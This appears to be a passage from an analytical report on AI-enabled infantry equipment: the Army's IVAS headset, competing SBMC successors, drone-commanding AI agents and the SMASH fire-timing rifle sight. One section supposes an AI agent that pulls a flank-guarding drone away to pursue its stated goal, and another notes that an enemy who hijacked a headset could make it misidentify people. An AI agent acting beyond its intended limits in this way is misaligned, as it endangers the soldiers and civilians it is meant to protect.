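After the 2022 test, the Army blamed the soldiers' rejection of IVAS on its reliability, low-light sensors and shape. It divided the repairs between new versions and kept buying. Task & Purpose reports that Congress, in the defence act for fiscal 2023, cut $360 million from the planned purchase and restored $300 million for existing night-vision goggles.

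| Version | Number made | Main changes | Operational test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | About 5,000 | First production version | June 2022 |
| 1.1 | About 5,000 | Better low-light sensor and reliability | None |
| 1.2 | More than 400 prototypes | Lower display with a counterweight, narrower field of view | Planned for April 2025, then cancelled |

The Army ordered the 1.1 headsets in December 2022, and Shear says their new sensor performed about as well as the PVS-14, a standard night-vision goggle. That would have fixed a serious fault, but it also shows how far IVAS had lagged behind standard equipment. Version 1.2 was supposed to fix the remaining faults. Two squads tried it in August 2024 at a base in Washington state. DOT&E observed the event but did not count it as an operational test.

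Price was a growing problem. The 1.0 headsets cost about $46,000 each. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026), the Army asked for $255 million for fiscal 2025 to buy 3,162 of the 1.2 displays. That is about $81,000 each, and at that price the full 121,500 would have cost nearly $10 billion. Defense Daily's *Army Acquisition Chief* quotes Bush calling the cost "still prohibitive" even as performance improved.

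In February 2025 Microsoft asked the Army to let it transfer the contract to Anduril. DOT&E records that the Army agreed in April and that month also cancelled the assessment of version 1.2 and stopped testing and production. The Army now plans to use 400 of the version 1.2 headsets to inform the design of a successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command.

GAO and the Army disagree about how good the last version, 1.2, was. GAO says it did not adequately fix the weight on the helmet or the poor performance in low light. Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them* reports an Army spokeswoman's statement that 1.2 had improved its sensors and reliability enough, but was unaffordable at scale. The cancelled assessment might have settled this. Some soldiers nevertheless told the same outlet in August 2025 that they were using IVAS on a real mission, patrolling the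 Mexican border.

### Faults of IVAS and limits of any headset

Several of the worst problems were specific to this headset and do not prove that the next one will fail. Engineers can build a display that survives the shock of a rifle shot, a lens that fogs less and a better low-light camera, and they can write software that crashes less often.

The existing equipment that soldiers preferred to the headset in 2022 included the Enhanced Night Vision Goggle–Binocular, which also puts map symbols in the eyepiece, so the case does not show that soldiers reject overlays as such. In part, they were choosing between two worn displays, and they chose the one that let them see and shoot better.

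Other problems will be harder to fix. A headset needs cameras, optics and a structure to hold them, and the wearer's head has to support their weight. Designers can save weight by shrinking the display, but then it covers less of the scene. Microsoft and the Army planned to cut the field of view from 80 to 70 degrees after the 2021 trial, and version 1.2 reduced it to 60. If those figures measure width, the display's coverage of a street front 20 metres away fell from about 34 metres to about 23.

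Display lag is another difficulty. If a soldier turns his head at 100 degrees per second and the display lags by a twentieth of a second, the picture is 5 degrees behind. At 50 metres, that puts a symbol more than 4 metres from the man it is supposed to mark. Faster electronics and software that predicts head movement can reduce the error, but head movement is hard to predict when a soldier is running, ducking and turning. The mismatch between what the eyes see and what the body feels can also cause nausea. The Congressional Research Service notes that some users of commercial headsets have symptoms similar to those of the IVAS testers.

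A display also has to emit light for its wearer to see it, and designers can reduce the light that leaks out more easily than they can eliminate it. The display needs power too, and in its fiscal 2021 report the test office told the Army to work out how soldiers would charge their batteries on a 72-hour mission. Running target recognition on equipment the soldier wears would use more power.

The headset's network connection also creates a risk of remote tampering that ordinary night-vision goggles without a data link do not carry. The 2022 test found the headset vulnerable to cyberattack and electronic warfare, though the details remain classified. The Congressional Research Service warns that an enemy who gained control of the successor headset could make it misidentify people, which could lead soldiers to shoot civilians or each other.

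Attention is a separate problem, which laboratory experiments examine more directly than these field tests did. But the field tests do suggest that an army should judge AI in a headset by comparing soldiers using their existing equipment, soldiers wearing the headset with its AI off, and soldiers wearing it with the AI on. If, for example, they hit 60, 48 and 54 targets respectively, a supplier who compared only the last two groups could truthfully report that AI had raised hits by an eighth, even though the soldiers would have done better with their existing equipment.

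## The competing successors: Anduril, Rivet and Elbit

The US Army calls its second attempt at an infantry headset Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC). As with IVAS, the Army wants night vision, maps and messages in one display, but it now also wants AI and drone control. This time it is paying three companies for prototypes before committing to buy any headset in quantity.

The first contracts, in September 2025, went to Anduril, a defence company whose founder, Palmer Luckey, created the Oculus virtual-reality headset, and Rivet, a startup partly funded by Palantir. Defense One's *Anduril and Palantir-backed startup Rivet go head-to-head* (2025) puts the contracts at $159 million and $195 million. Elbit America, the US arm of an Israeli arms maker, joined in March 2026 with a $120.5 million contract, according to *Elbit America Awarded U.S. Army Contract to Establish a New Class* (Hartley,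 2026). The three contracts total about $475 million, roughly a quarter of the estimated cost of IVAS.

| | Anduril | Rivet | Elbit America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | $159 million | $195 million | $120.5 million |
| Design | Glasses with fold-down night cameras, then a digital night goggle | Glasses wired to a small body-worn computer | Head-worn display combining several sensors |
| Main partners | Meta, Oakley | Palantir, Wilcox | Booz Allen Hamilton |
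| Prototypes | Low hundreds built, 170 redesigned ones due | 70 delivered out of 470 | Promised for 2026 |

UploadVR reports that Rivet's contract covers 470 "production representative" devices, which works out at about $415,000 each, including the design work. Terrill reported the first 70 deliveries in October 2026, thirteen months into what the Congressional Research Service describes as an 18-month prototyping sprint. Anduril has built more headsets, but DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) reports that the company still owns them and that they do not count as formal deliveries. Anduril will formally deliver 170 redesigned headsets, and testing is due to start in late January or early February 2027. Elbit said it would deliver and test prototypes in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development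 Effort, Will Test Prototypes*.

Quay Barnett, who runs Anduril's soldier equipment business, says the Army could choose a winner and order production in fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. Luckey expects the Army to end up with dozens of different headsets rather than a single winner, most of them adapted from commercial devices and made by companies outside the current competition. He may be right, but that outcome would also suit Anduril, which holds a separate Army contract for the software that connects the headsets to the chain of command.

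### The designs

Anduril's first version consists of glasses, a bar of night cameras that folds down over them after dark, a computer, a battery and a hand controller. Barnett called this version a good starting point but told reporters that "we don't believe that this is the right solution for nighttime use". The replacement puts small high-resolution screens close to the eyes. Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2, Eyes Potential Army Downselect* reports that the replacement widens the horizontal field of view by almost 70%, and DefenseScoop specifies that this is relative to current night-vision systems. If the baseline is the usual 40-degree goggle, the new view is about 68 degrees wide, somewhat wider than in the last version of IVAS.

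Anduril's digital goggle would let soldiers use the same overlays by day and night, but it would bring back IVAS's risk of camera lag at night.

Rivet's Hard Spec looks like a thick pair of ordinary glasses. Rivet's chief executive, Dave Marra, said in Defense One's *Army picks startup Rivet to build AI-enabled soldier glasses* (2025) that the lenses also have to protect the eyes from fragments and enemy lasers. For night use, an infrared camera and two low-light cameras on the front of the helmet can send their picture to the glasses, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Anduril Selected for US Army’s Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver Program* (2025). Soldiers can also wear the glasses with the night-vision goggle they already have.

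Marra wants the glasses to recognise "nouns on the battlefield", and his examples include a good guy and a bad guy. A camera can pick up the visible features of a rifle or a truck, but whether someone is a bad guy depends on whose side he is on and what he is doing, much of which the camera may not show. A detector trained on such labels would have to guess from clothes, equipment and posture.

Militarnyi's *U.S. Company Launches Augmented Reality Glasses for Military Use* says future updates should add facial recognition. The longer the watch list, the more false matches the software would produce. Suppose it wrongly matches two different faces once in 100,000 comparisons, and the list has 1,000 names. Each passer-by then has about a 1% chance of a false match, so a patrol that scans 2,000 people can expect about 20 false matches, even if none of those people are on the list.

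Elbit has published less about its design. Hartley's announcement says the headset combines live sensors with positioning data, and that Booz Allen Hamilton supplies the networking software and "AI-enabled insights". It also says the soldiers who win will "decide in milliseconds, and act with absolute certainty". But a person needs about 200 milliseconds just to react to a flash of light, and a detector that produces confidence scores cannot provide certainty.

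A less ambitious option is to connect a goggle that soldiers already like. Munoz, in *Special Report*, describes a plan by L3Harris and Anduril to link the Enhanced Night Vision Goggle–Binocular to Lattice, Anduril's software for merging sensor data and sharing it between devices. The companies promised a prototype for Project Convergence, a large Army exercise that ended in July 2026, but do not appear to have published any results. Janes places this work in the software part of SBMC, so the goggle is not a fourth entry in the headset competition. It could still be a strong alternative, because soldiers in the 2022 IVAS test preferred their existing equipment, which included this goggle, and adding a data link changes less than replacing everything on the soldier's face. The Army also keeps buying simpler devices. In October 2026, FW-MAG reported a $55 million award to L3Harris for another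 night-vision goggle, NOVA, which is going straight into full-rate production.

### What soldiers have tested

Only one soldier test since the summer of 2026 has a public account. In about early August, members of the 75th Ranger Regiment tried Anduril's first version at the company's test site in Seattle, in what Barnett called "field-like conditions". Anduril says it is waiting for the Army's permission to publish the Rangers' comments. Rangers are a demanding audience, and those who tried IVAS in 2019 saw little improvement over their own equipment. But outsiders would learn much less from even glowing comments than from a direct comparison with existing equipment, like the one in the 2022 IVAS test. No such comparison is public for any SBMC headset, and neither are error rates for target recognition.

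Earlier tests covered parts of the system. *Soldier Borne Mission Command Surrogate System C1M1 2025* (Montanaro, 2025) reports that soldiers from the 10th Mountain Division used a stand-in device to exchange digital messages in Louisiana in August 2025. Anduril says its software has been through four soldier exercises, according to Soldier Systems Daily.

Rivet planned to take at least a dozen sets to soldiers every 45 or 90 days, stay for the whole exercise, which might last 72 hours, and then revise the hardware and software. This is a good way to find snagging cables and confusing menus, but a much weaker way to find rare errors. Twelve soldiers using the glasses for 72 hours produce 864 soldier-hours of use. If the software makes no serious mistakes in that time, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 288 soldier-hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company of 120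 soldiers would see about 30 serious mistakes in a 72-hour mission.

Frequent updates make this harder, because an error rate measured on one version may not hold for the next. Anduril says it has cut the time for a wireless update from two days to 15 minutes, and that updates go to the field daily. Fast updates help if a detector starts marking farm tools as rifles, but they could also leave soldiers using software that nobody has tested in an exercise. An army could partly solve this by running every new version on the same large set of recorded scenes before sending it out.

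The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has said it will cover SBMC in future annual reports. Luckey says his company's devices do not make people sick, a claim that would be fairly easy to test independently.

### Anduril's EagleEye helmet

Anduril announced its EagleEye family of headsets in October 2025 and has developed it with its own money. One version is the basis of the company's SBMC entry. Defense Daily's *Anduril Unveils EagleEye AI-Powered Headsets, Building Variant For Army’s SBMC Program* reports that Luckey has put the investment at "hundreds of millions". Anduril exhibited the SBMC version, which has light Oakley glasses, beside a heavier one that encloses the whole face to protect it from blast. Two more versions are for a customer outside the Army.

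According to Anduril's announcement, EagleEye would combine ballistic protection with side and rear sensors, directional sound and a radio signal detector. The wearer could direct drones, call for artillery and track enemies behind walls. Tracking them this way relies on detections from other sensors, which may be wrong or out of date.

A reviewer at Soldier Systems Daily admires Luckey and Lattice but called EagleEye "easily the most overhyped defense product release in years". As of October 2025, Anduril had not published the helmet's weight or how well it stopped bullets and fragments, which are the first things a soldier would ask about. The reviewer also doubted the plan to build a computer and battery into an armour plate. Others have tried parts of that idea without success, and a hit the soldier survives could still destroy the computer.

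Outside the United States, interest in such a headset is clearest in Australia. Majumdar, in *Anduril promotes new AI-based combat helmet for Australia*, reports that Anduril's Australian subsidiary displayed EagleEye in Canberra in November 2025 and suggested it for two military programmes, Land 300 for close combat and Land 4140 for communications and decision-making. The subsidiary's chief executive, David Goodrich, proposed starting with software that pools data from the devices Australian soldiers already carry. This was a sales pitch, not an order. Allies that adopted the same system could share detections more easily, but they would also share its models' blind spots.

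### One task, from a spoken order to a strike

Developers envision tasks such as responding when shells land near a platoon. A soldier sends a drone to search, software recognises a likely artillery unit, the system proposes a strike and the chain of command approves it. Companies and the US military have demonstrated most of these steps separately, but apparently not the whole sequence through one of the new headsets.

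The soldier says, "Search the woods north of the bridge for guns." Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text. A language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text, then turns the sentence into a drone command with a search area, a height and a list of objects to look for. Noise can cause the speech-recognition software to transcribe "north" as "south". Even with a perfect transcript, the language model can choose the wrong height, because the soldier did not give one, or the wrong bridge, because there may be two nearby. The display could reduce these errors by drawing the search area on a map and waiting for the soldier to confirm it. The soldier would still need a silent control for when the enemy is close enough to hear.

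The order then goes to the drone by radio. Anduril says it has used an IVAS 1.2 headset to task drones more than three kilometres away, without a dedicated pilot. Ordinary navigation software can handle most of this step.

A vision model processes the camera feed from above the woods and puts boxes around three objects it classifies as howitzers. They might be decoys, wrecks or trailers loaded with logs, and the model may have missed a fourth gun under a net. Correctly identifying the type of gun may not establish whose it is. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use Soviet-designed howitzers, so the system needs current positions for friendly artillery. Calling the three objects an artillery unit is a further inference, based on their number and arrangement.

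Next, software matches the target with a weapon. The US Air Force tested this in a 2025 experiment called DASH 2, which Soldier Systems Daily also covers. The programs returned recommendations in under ten seconds, and two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Overall, the programs were about as accurate as human crews. In one case, however, only 70% of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force estimated that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%. At 70%, a list of 300 options would contain 90 invalid ones. No commander could read the whole list, so the software's ranking of the options matters a great deal.

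A language model might also write the summary that goes with the proposal, and a mistake there would be less obvious than a mistranslation of the soldier's order. For example, the vision model might output "howitzer" with a score of 0.7. If the summary reads "three howitzers in the woods, no civilians present", it leaves out that uncertainty. "No civilians present" may also mean only that the drone did not detect any under the trees.

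Finally, the chain of command reviews the proposal. The 4th Infantry Division has used much of the necessary software in live-fire training. In the Ivy Sting 1 exercise, its soldiers fired 26 artillery missions through a network built on Lattice, with Palantir software managing the targets. Gun crews were digitally ready in under 30 seconds. *Army leaders* (U.S. Army, 2026) reports that the Army is ready to extend the wider command network to the whole force, and that this network should let everyone from individual soldiers to corps headquarters run AI software.

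Sending a target to the artillery faster does not make the target more certain. The soldier who started the search was too far away to see the suspected enemy guns, and an officer who reads only the summary has not seen them either. If nobody looks at the drone's image, the strike depends on one vision model's classification, however many people approve it. The officer should at least see the image, when it was taken and the model's score. Independent evidence, such as a radar track that traces incoming shells back to the same woods, would be better still.

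### An agent between the soldier and the robots

Rivet's chief executive wants to go further and have the soldier command an AI agent, which would command the robots and drones. Such an agent is usually a language model running in a loop. It receives a goal, chooses an action, checks the result and chooses another until it judges the goal complete. The soldier could say, "Find the guns that are shelling us", and the agent would decide which drones to send and where.

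The agent is appealing because a soldier cannot steer four drones and watch a street at the same time. Marra also wants soldiers to control robots without much training. But if the agent gives each of four drones a new order every 30 seconds, it issues 480 orders an hour, and nobody in a firefight can check them all. The soldier could approve the plan at the start and then deal only with exceptions, but the agent would have to recognise them.

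An agent could also follow the order well and still do harm. If one of the four drones is watching the platoon's flank, sending it to join the search is sensible when the only stated goal is to find the guns. A human subordinate might ask before leaving the flank unguarded, or would know not to without being told. Developers can give the agent more context, but it would be safer to put the most important limits in separate software that the agent cannot change. Such limits could include keeping one drone above the platoon, barring all drones from crossing a certain line, and preventing any weapon from firing on the agent's order.

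### The makers' case, and the problem of attention

The companies make a serious case for these devices. A soldier might replace several gadgets with one, share a sighting without a long radio description and know where friendly troops are before firing. Anduril says it has cut some functions from 21 button presses to two. In an announcement for Elbit, Hartley promises squads in which every soldier benefits from what the others see.

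The promise to reduce friendly-fire deaths matters because soldiers in the 2022 IVAS test had trouble telling friend from foe. Anduril says EagleEye can show a teammate's exact position inside a building, including the floor. This could save lives, but the position has to be very accurate. If floors are three metres apart, a vertical error of just over a metre and a half can show a teammate on the wrong one. A friendly symbol is a good reason to hold fire, but a missing symbol is not evidence that someone is an enemy, because allied troops, civilians and soldiers with flat batteries may not have one.

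Shared detections can also make weak evidence look strong. If one headset mistakes a shovel for a rifle and sends the detection to a nine-soldier squad, all nine may see an armed man because of the same error, without any independent confirmation. A display could prevent this misunderstanding by showing which device made the detection and whether another had detected the same thing independently.

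Jonathan Wong, a researcher at the think tank RAND, has doubts about how these devices would affect soldiers' attention. Elbit promises awareness "without burden, distraction, or delay", but soldiers need time to look at the symbols on a display. A message about a drone two kilometres away might arrive just as someone opens a door across the street. Anduril has partly recognised the problem by giving its controller a quick way to clear the display and restore the normal view. This should help when soldiers know they are overloaded, but a soldier absorbed in a target cue may not realise that he needs to clear the display.

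### Weight, power and radio signals

Barnett says Anduril's full heads-up display weighs about 110 grams. This figure appears to cover only the glasses, not the night cameras, computer, battery and controller. Moving parts from the head to the body spares the neck, but the soldier still carries them. FW-MAG quotes an Army sergeant's warning that excessive loads impair thinking as well as physical performance, so a heavy device could make its wearer worse at judging the information it provides. The magazine also raises the possibility of larger squads to carry the new equipment.

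Batteries could easily outweigh the display. Suppose the display, computer and radio together draw 15 watts. Over 72 hours they would use 1,080 watt-hours, so the soldier would have to carry eight 150-watt-hour batteries, at about a kilogram each, or find somewhere to recharge. Using the system for only six hours a day would cut this to two batteries, which is a strong argument for a headset that still works as a simple goggle when most of its functions are off.

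AI adds to the demand for power. Barnett sees great potential in "frontier models being body worn". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and their size makes this difficult. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up four gigabytes and can fit on a small computer. One with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes and far more computing power. A body-worn system will therefore probably run a smaller model or connect to a larger one over the network. A smaller model would make more mistakes on difficult requests, while a larger one would become unavailable if the connection failed, perhaps halfway through a task. A practical design might use both, but the soldier would need to know when the system had lost contact with the larger model.

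Frag Out! Magazine's *Kägwerks & Anduril Deliver Next-Generation Soldier Borne Mission Command* describes a body-worn device with its own computer and a mesh-network radio. Each radio can relay messages for the others, so messages can take another path when a hill blocks one link or a radio fails. The drawback is that a soldier with nothing to send may still transmit, because the radio is relaying someone else's map update or video.

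An enemy can detect these signals even if it can't read them. In open space, a receiver a hundred times as sensitive can pick up a transmission from ten times as far away. A signal strong enough to reach a drone at three kilometres might then be detectable at 30, although hills and buildings would often block it. Designers can reduce the risk by using directional antennas, lower power and short bursts, and by sending a few words or coordinates instead of live video.

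Breaking Defense reports that the Army has requested $34.2 million to buy up to 60 systems that show commanders how easily others can detect their command posts from radio signals. A squad wearing networked headsets would need similar information and an easy way to stop transmitting. But a soldier who stops transmitting also stops sending position updates, so the symbol marking that soldier as friendly on everyone else's display will soon be out of date or gone.

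## Rifle sights that choose the moment of firing

American, British and Israeli troops already have a rifle sight, SMASH, that uses AI to time the shot. Made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, it tracks an object the soldier has selected. When the soldier presses the trigger, the sight holds the shot until its computer predicts a hit. The US Army's new XM157 sight calculates where to aim but leaves the timing to the soldier.

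### From lock to shot

A small drone is hard to hit with a rifle because it moves while the bullet is in the air. The bullet takes about a fifth of a second to travel 150 metres, and a drone crossing at 15 metres per second covers 3 metres in that time, so the soldier has to aim that far ahead of it. A drone 30 centimetres wide also spans only about a tenth of a degree of the soldier's view at that distance, so the sway from an ordinary breath can be enough to miss.

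SMASH deals with both problems. According to Janes, it finds a target in its field of view and draws a box around it, and the soldier locks on with a switch near the front of the rifle. The software then tracks the target and calculates how far ahead to aim. *Drone busting* (Lange, 2025) describes the next steps as instructors teach them at Fort Sill, where US forces learn to fight drones. The soldier starts to squeeze the trigger, but the rifle doesn't fire. Crosshairs appear in the sight, and the soldier lines them up with the target. Once the computer predicts a good chance of a hit, it sends a command to the pistol grip, which lets the soldier complete the trigger pull.

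SMASH cannot turn the barrel, so it waits for the soldier's own movements to bring the rifle into line. An unsteady soldier may wait longer for the shot.

Soldiers can also shoot without the computer's help. *Marines to field new smart scope to help shoot down small drones* (Schogol, 2025) reports that SMASH works as an ordinary red-dot sight until the soldier engages it, and the soldier can unlock it to fire at will. A double click switches it from ground targets to drones.

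*This 'Guaranteed Hit' Tech Could Be Added to Army's Next-Gen Squad Weapon* (2020) raised the possibility of putting SMASH on the Army's next rifle. The Army instead fitted that rifle with the XM157 sight, which it now calls the M157. The sight has a laser rangefinder, weather sensors and a ballistic calculator, and it displays a corrected aiming point, for example above a distant target to allow for the bullet's drop. None of this requires AI, and the Pentagon test office's list of the sight's parts includes nothing that controls the trigger.

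| | Ordinary sight | XM157 | SMASH, locked on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier |
| Calculating where to aim | Soldier | Sight | Sight |
| Lining up the rifle | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier |
| Timing the shot | Soldier | Soldier | Sight, while the soldier holds the trigger |

### Buyers and battlefields

Most armies that buy SMASH do so to shoot down small drones. Jamming often works too, but not against drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable. Schogol's *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones* (2026) quotes the company's US head saying the sight is useful against those. Britain ordered 225 sights in 2023 for £4.6 million, according to the British Army's *Game-changing anti-drone weapon sight for Army's close combat soldiers*. Army Recognition reports that the US Army placed a $13 million order in May 2025 and another for $10.7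 million a year later.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, a Pentagon task force bought 210 Smart Shooter sights to help defend bases in the United States. The U.S. Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force Awards Critical Counter-UAS Contract* gives a price of $6.1 million, which includes a second counter-drone system. Smart Shooter's share appears to have been $2.4 million, or about $11,400 per sight. The task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said the purchase "does not solve that problem" of drone defence but was a step in the right direction.

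The same task force signed a three-year contract in September worth up to $150 million. Globes' *Smart Shooter wins $150m US drone interception deal* (2026) notes that the task force has not committed to spending that amount. The company says US forces already use thousands of its sights. The Jerusalem Post's *Smart Shooter secures $150m. contract for SMASH 2000LE counter-drone systems* also lists Israel, Germany and several other NATO members as users. In November, The Jerusalem Post reported a $1.1 million sale in a new European market.

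Combat use is best documented for Israel. Globes reports that troops used a Smart Shooter sight against attack drones in the war that began in October 2023, and the Israeli military has released a photograph of a soldier using SMASH in Lebanon. Task & Purpose has reported that American special operations forces tested the system in Syria, and *Marines on way to Middle East seen using rifles* (Schogol, 2026) describes marines training with it aboard ship. Neither account shows that Americans have fired it in combat.

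Soldiers can also use SMASH against people. At a US Army Reserve exercise in June 2026, one assessor praised how quickly it let soldiers switch between ground targets and drones (Yates, 2026, *75th USARIC Technology Assessment Teams evaluate C-sUAS at OSJ 26*). Smart Shooter has promoted SMASH for shooting a captor hiding behind a hostage.

### Test results and sales figures

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has published more about the XM157 than any independent body has about SMASH, and much of it is critical. Soldiers rated the XM157's usability "below average/failing" after a demonstration in October 2023, according to DOT&E's *Next Generation Squad Weapons (NGSW) Weapons and Ammunition (W&A)*. The new rifle with the sight mounted also had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. The Army made technical changes and began issuing the sight in March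 2024.

A larger assessment followed at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, that October. DOT&E reports that soldiers consistently passed their marksmanship qualification and could engage targets at long distances, but complained about the sight's ergonomics. Most of the machine guns fitted with it failed to hold their zero, the alignment between the aiming point and where the bullet lands.

A lost zero would also affect SMASH. If the sight had shifted by a tenth of a degree, the round would land about 26 centimetres off at 150 metres and miss the drone, even if the computer had timed the shot correctly. There is no public evidence that SMASH has this fault, but there is very little public evidence about its reliability at all.

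The figure most often cited for SMASH is 95%, which sources use in two senses. DroneXL (2026) says the rifle will not fire until the computer estimates the chance of a hit at above 95%. Calibre Defence's *DSEI UK 2025 SMASH 3000 for heavy machine guns unveiled* gives 95% as a reported hit rate against small drones, presumably at 100 to 200 metres. The predicted chance of a hit matches the actual hit rate only if the computer's predictions are well calibrated. Both are best treated as makers' figures.

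Even a true 95% hit rate could be misleading, because it leaves out drones the sight never allows a shot at. If 100 drones fly past, the sight allows one shot at each of 60, and 57 of those shots hit, the hit rate is 95% but 43 drones get through.

The other published results don't settle the matter. Shephard Media's *Dutch Army tests SMASH counter-UAS solution* quotes a statement, apparently the company's, that SMASH destroyed every target in a Dutch trial at up to 150 metres. That means little without the number of drones and rounds. Britain's experimental battalion tried the sight before the 2023 order, but the announcement gave no results. Yates writes that SMASH can "guarantee first-round hits", but reports only soldiers' comments. At Fort Sill, students often learn to shoot at drones that a colleague has jammed and frozen in the air, so a good score there would not show how well the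 sight works against a drone diving at a trench.

A fair test would compare SMASH with cheaper weapons. *The Army turns to an old standby to take down drones* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Army recently had soldiers shoot at drones with shotguns to create a control group for counter-drone technology. It would be useful to test a rifle with SMASH, a rifle with an ordinary red-dot sight and a shotgun against the same drones, with the same shooters.

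### Between the squeeze and the shot

A soldier using SMASH agrees to a shot that may come at any time while the trigger stays pressed, whereas an ordinary rifle fires almost as soon as the soldier decides to shoot. Paul Bliefernich, an instructor at Fort Sill, told Lange that the wait can last from a few seconds to two minutes. That range comes from training against drones and the balloons attached to them, which are very hard to hit. The wait would probably be far shorter for a man standing 100 metres away, who is a much easier target.

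Even a short delay before firing matters when the target is a person. A man can drop his rifle and raise his hands in about two seconds, and if he is clearly surrendering, the law forbids shooting him. A civilian walking at an ordinary pace covers about 4 metres in three seconds, enough to step from a doorway into the line of fire.

SMASH predicts whether the round will hit the tracked object. Nothing in the public descriptions suggests that it checks whether the object is still a lawful target, and a man who drops his rifle is still the tracked object. Surrender could even trigger the shot, because a man who stops and raises his hands is easier to hit than one who is running, and the computer may first predict a hit at that moment.

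Critics of autonomous weapons usually object that machines cannot recognise the subtle cues that someone is surrendering. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) sets out this objection before defending such weapons, and the philosophical paper *Twenty Seconds to Comply* is devoted to the problem. SMASH raises a different problem, because a human is looking at the target and can recognise raised hands but may struggle to act on them in time.

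*Targeting people* (2019), from Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, covers attacks in which the people who decide to use force do not set its specific time and place. SMASH fits this description only on a very small scale, because the soldier has picked one object in plain view and leaves open only a few seconds. A drone released to search a valley for an hour leaves far more open. US policy determines whether the sight counts as a semi-autonomous weapon, but those few seconds matter to the person targeted however it is classified.

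A civilian who steps in front of the target may block the sight's view and break its lock, in which case the sight would presumably hold fire. A civilian who steps behind the target is in more danger, because the tracked image hardly changes and a rifle bullet can pass through a body. The soldier has to notice the civilian while concentrating on the crosshairs. The box around the target may also have made the soldier too sure that the man is hostile.

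The hostage example is the hardest case of the same problem. Smart Shooter says the computer "makes the split-second decision on the optimum moment to fire". The best moment for hitting the captor may not be the safest one for the hostage, who may be struggling. A 95% chance of hitting the captor would leave a 5% chance of missing him, and the hostage is closest to him.

### Letting go of the trigger

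The soldier can veto a shot by letting go of the trigger, for example if the target raises his hands. American Security Today reports that the weapon fires only if it is lined up with the target and the shooter is still holding down the trigger.

Suppose a man raises his hands in surrender while a soldier is holding the trigger and waiting for the SMASH sight's computer to fire, and that the soldier needs 0.6 seconds to recognise the surrender and release the trigger. If the computer is equally likely to fire at any moment in the three seconds after the man raises his hands, there is a one in five chance that it fires before the soldier lets go. Ordinary rifles have a similar gap, because a soldier cannot react to something that happens in the last fraction of a second before the shot.

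More importantly, if a soldier using SMASH presses the trigger and then gets distracted or hesitates to release it, the rifle still fires as soon as it lines up with the target, whereas a soldier who is distracted before pulling an ordinary rifle's trigger does not fire. The soldier can therefore veto the shot only while watching the target and ready to release the trigger.

Fear may make this harder, because frightened people tend to tighten their grip. Makers of industrial robots faced a similar problem with the hand-held switch that lets a technician work beside a moving arm. Some people clenched the switch in a panic instead of releasing it, so many modern switches have three positions and stop the arm when the hand opens or squeezes hard. A rifle can't easily copy this, since squeezing hard is how soldiers normally fire.

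A time limit would be more practical. SMASH already has separate modes for drones and ground targets. In the ground mode, the sight could cancel the shot after, say, one second and require the soldier to press the trigger again. Soldiers would miss some chances to hit a target, but each press would authorize a shot only briefly. They would still need a quick way to fire without the computer when someone is shooting at them, and Schogol's account suggests they have one.

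Being able to cancel a shot by releasing the trigger is probably an adequate safeguard against drones, but it is a much weaker one when the target is a person. An army could measure how weak by having soldiers aim at moving dummies, some of which raise their hands at random moments, and counting the wrongful shots with SMASH and with an ordinary sight. No army appears to have published such a test.

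### The case for fewer misses

The best argument for SMASH is that it could reduce the number of stray bullets. If soldiers with ordinary sights hit with one round in ten, they fire nine stray rounds for each hit on average. At the advertised hit rate of 95%, they would fire about one stray round for every 19 hits. Even at 60%, they would fire only two for every three hits. That could save lives on a street with people at the windows. It could also help when soldiers fire upwards at a drone over a town, because those rounds fall back to the ground.

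*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues more broadly that well-designed autonomous weapons can help make war less brutal. That hope is reasonable, but a more accurate rifle also makes a soldier who aims at the wrong person more likely to hit them.

Suppose soldiers fire one round at each of 100 people, 5 of whom are civilians they have mistaken for fighters. With a sight that gives them a 20% hit rate, they will hit one of those civilians and send 80 rounds astray. With a sight that gives them a 95% hit rate, they will hit nearly all 5 and send only 5 rounds astray. The better sight prevents 75 stray rounds, but soldiers using it hit about 4 more of the misidentified civilians. It reduces civilian casualties overall only if more than about one stray round in 20 would have hit a bystander, which is conceivable in a packed market but unlikely on most streets.

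This example overstates the harm from SMASH relative to ordinary sights in one way, because soldiers who miss usually fire again. Those with ordinary sights would eventually hit more of the 5 civilians and scatter more rounds. But the example may also understate the harm from SMASH, because it assumes that soldiers take the same shots with either sight. A soldier who would have held fire near a crowd might shoot with SMASH because a hit seems more likely.

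## Experiments on what soldiers miss when a display marks targets

A smart sight draws a box around one target, and a headset may draw several. These boxes could cause attentional tunnelling, which psychologists have studied since the 1990s, often with US military money and mostly in simulators. They agree that cues help people find marked targets faster. It is less clear how often people then miss an unmarked target that matters more. An early experiment found a large effect, but the two most relevant recent studies could not confirm one.

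### The first experiments, 1998 to 2003

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), 16 people wore glasses that simulated a helmet display while they searched hilly terrain projected on the walls of a small room. Eight were Army personnel, most of whom worked with officer cadets at the University of Illinois, and eight were civilian students or staff.

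On each trial, participants looked for a tank, a soldier or a land mine and pressed a button when they found one. For every tank and half the mines, an arrow pointed towards the target and became an aiming mark once the target was in view. The soldiers and the other mines had no cue. On one trial in ten, the terrain also contained a nuclear device, which had no cue of its own and was always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The researchers made the device stand out more from the background than the other targets, and told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else.

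People found marked mines much faster than unmarked ones, with no significant change in accuracy. But they reported the nuclear device 53% of the time when it was near a marked tank, compared with 72% when it was near an unmarked soldier.

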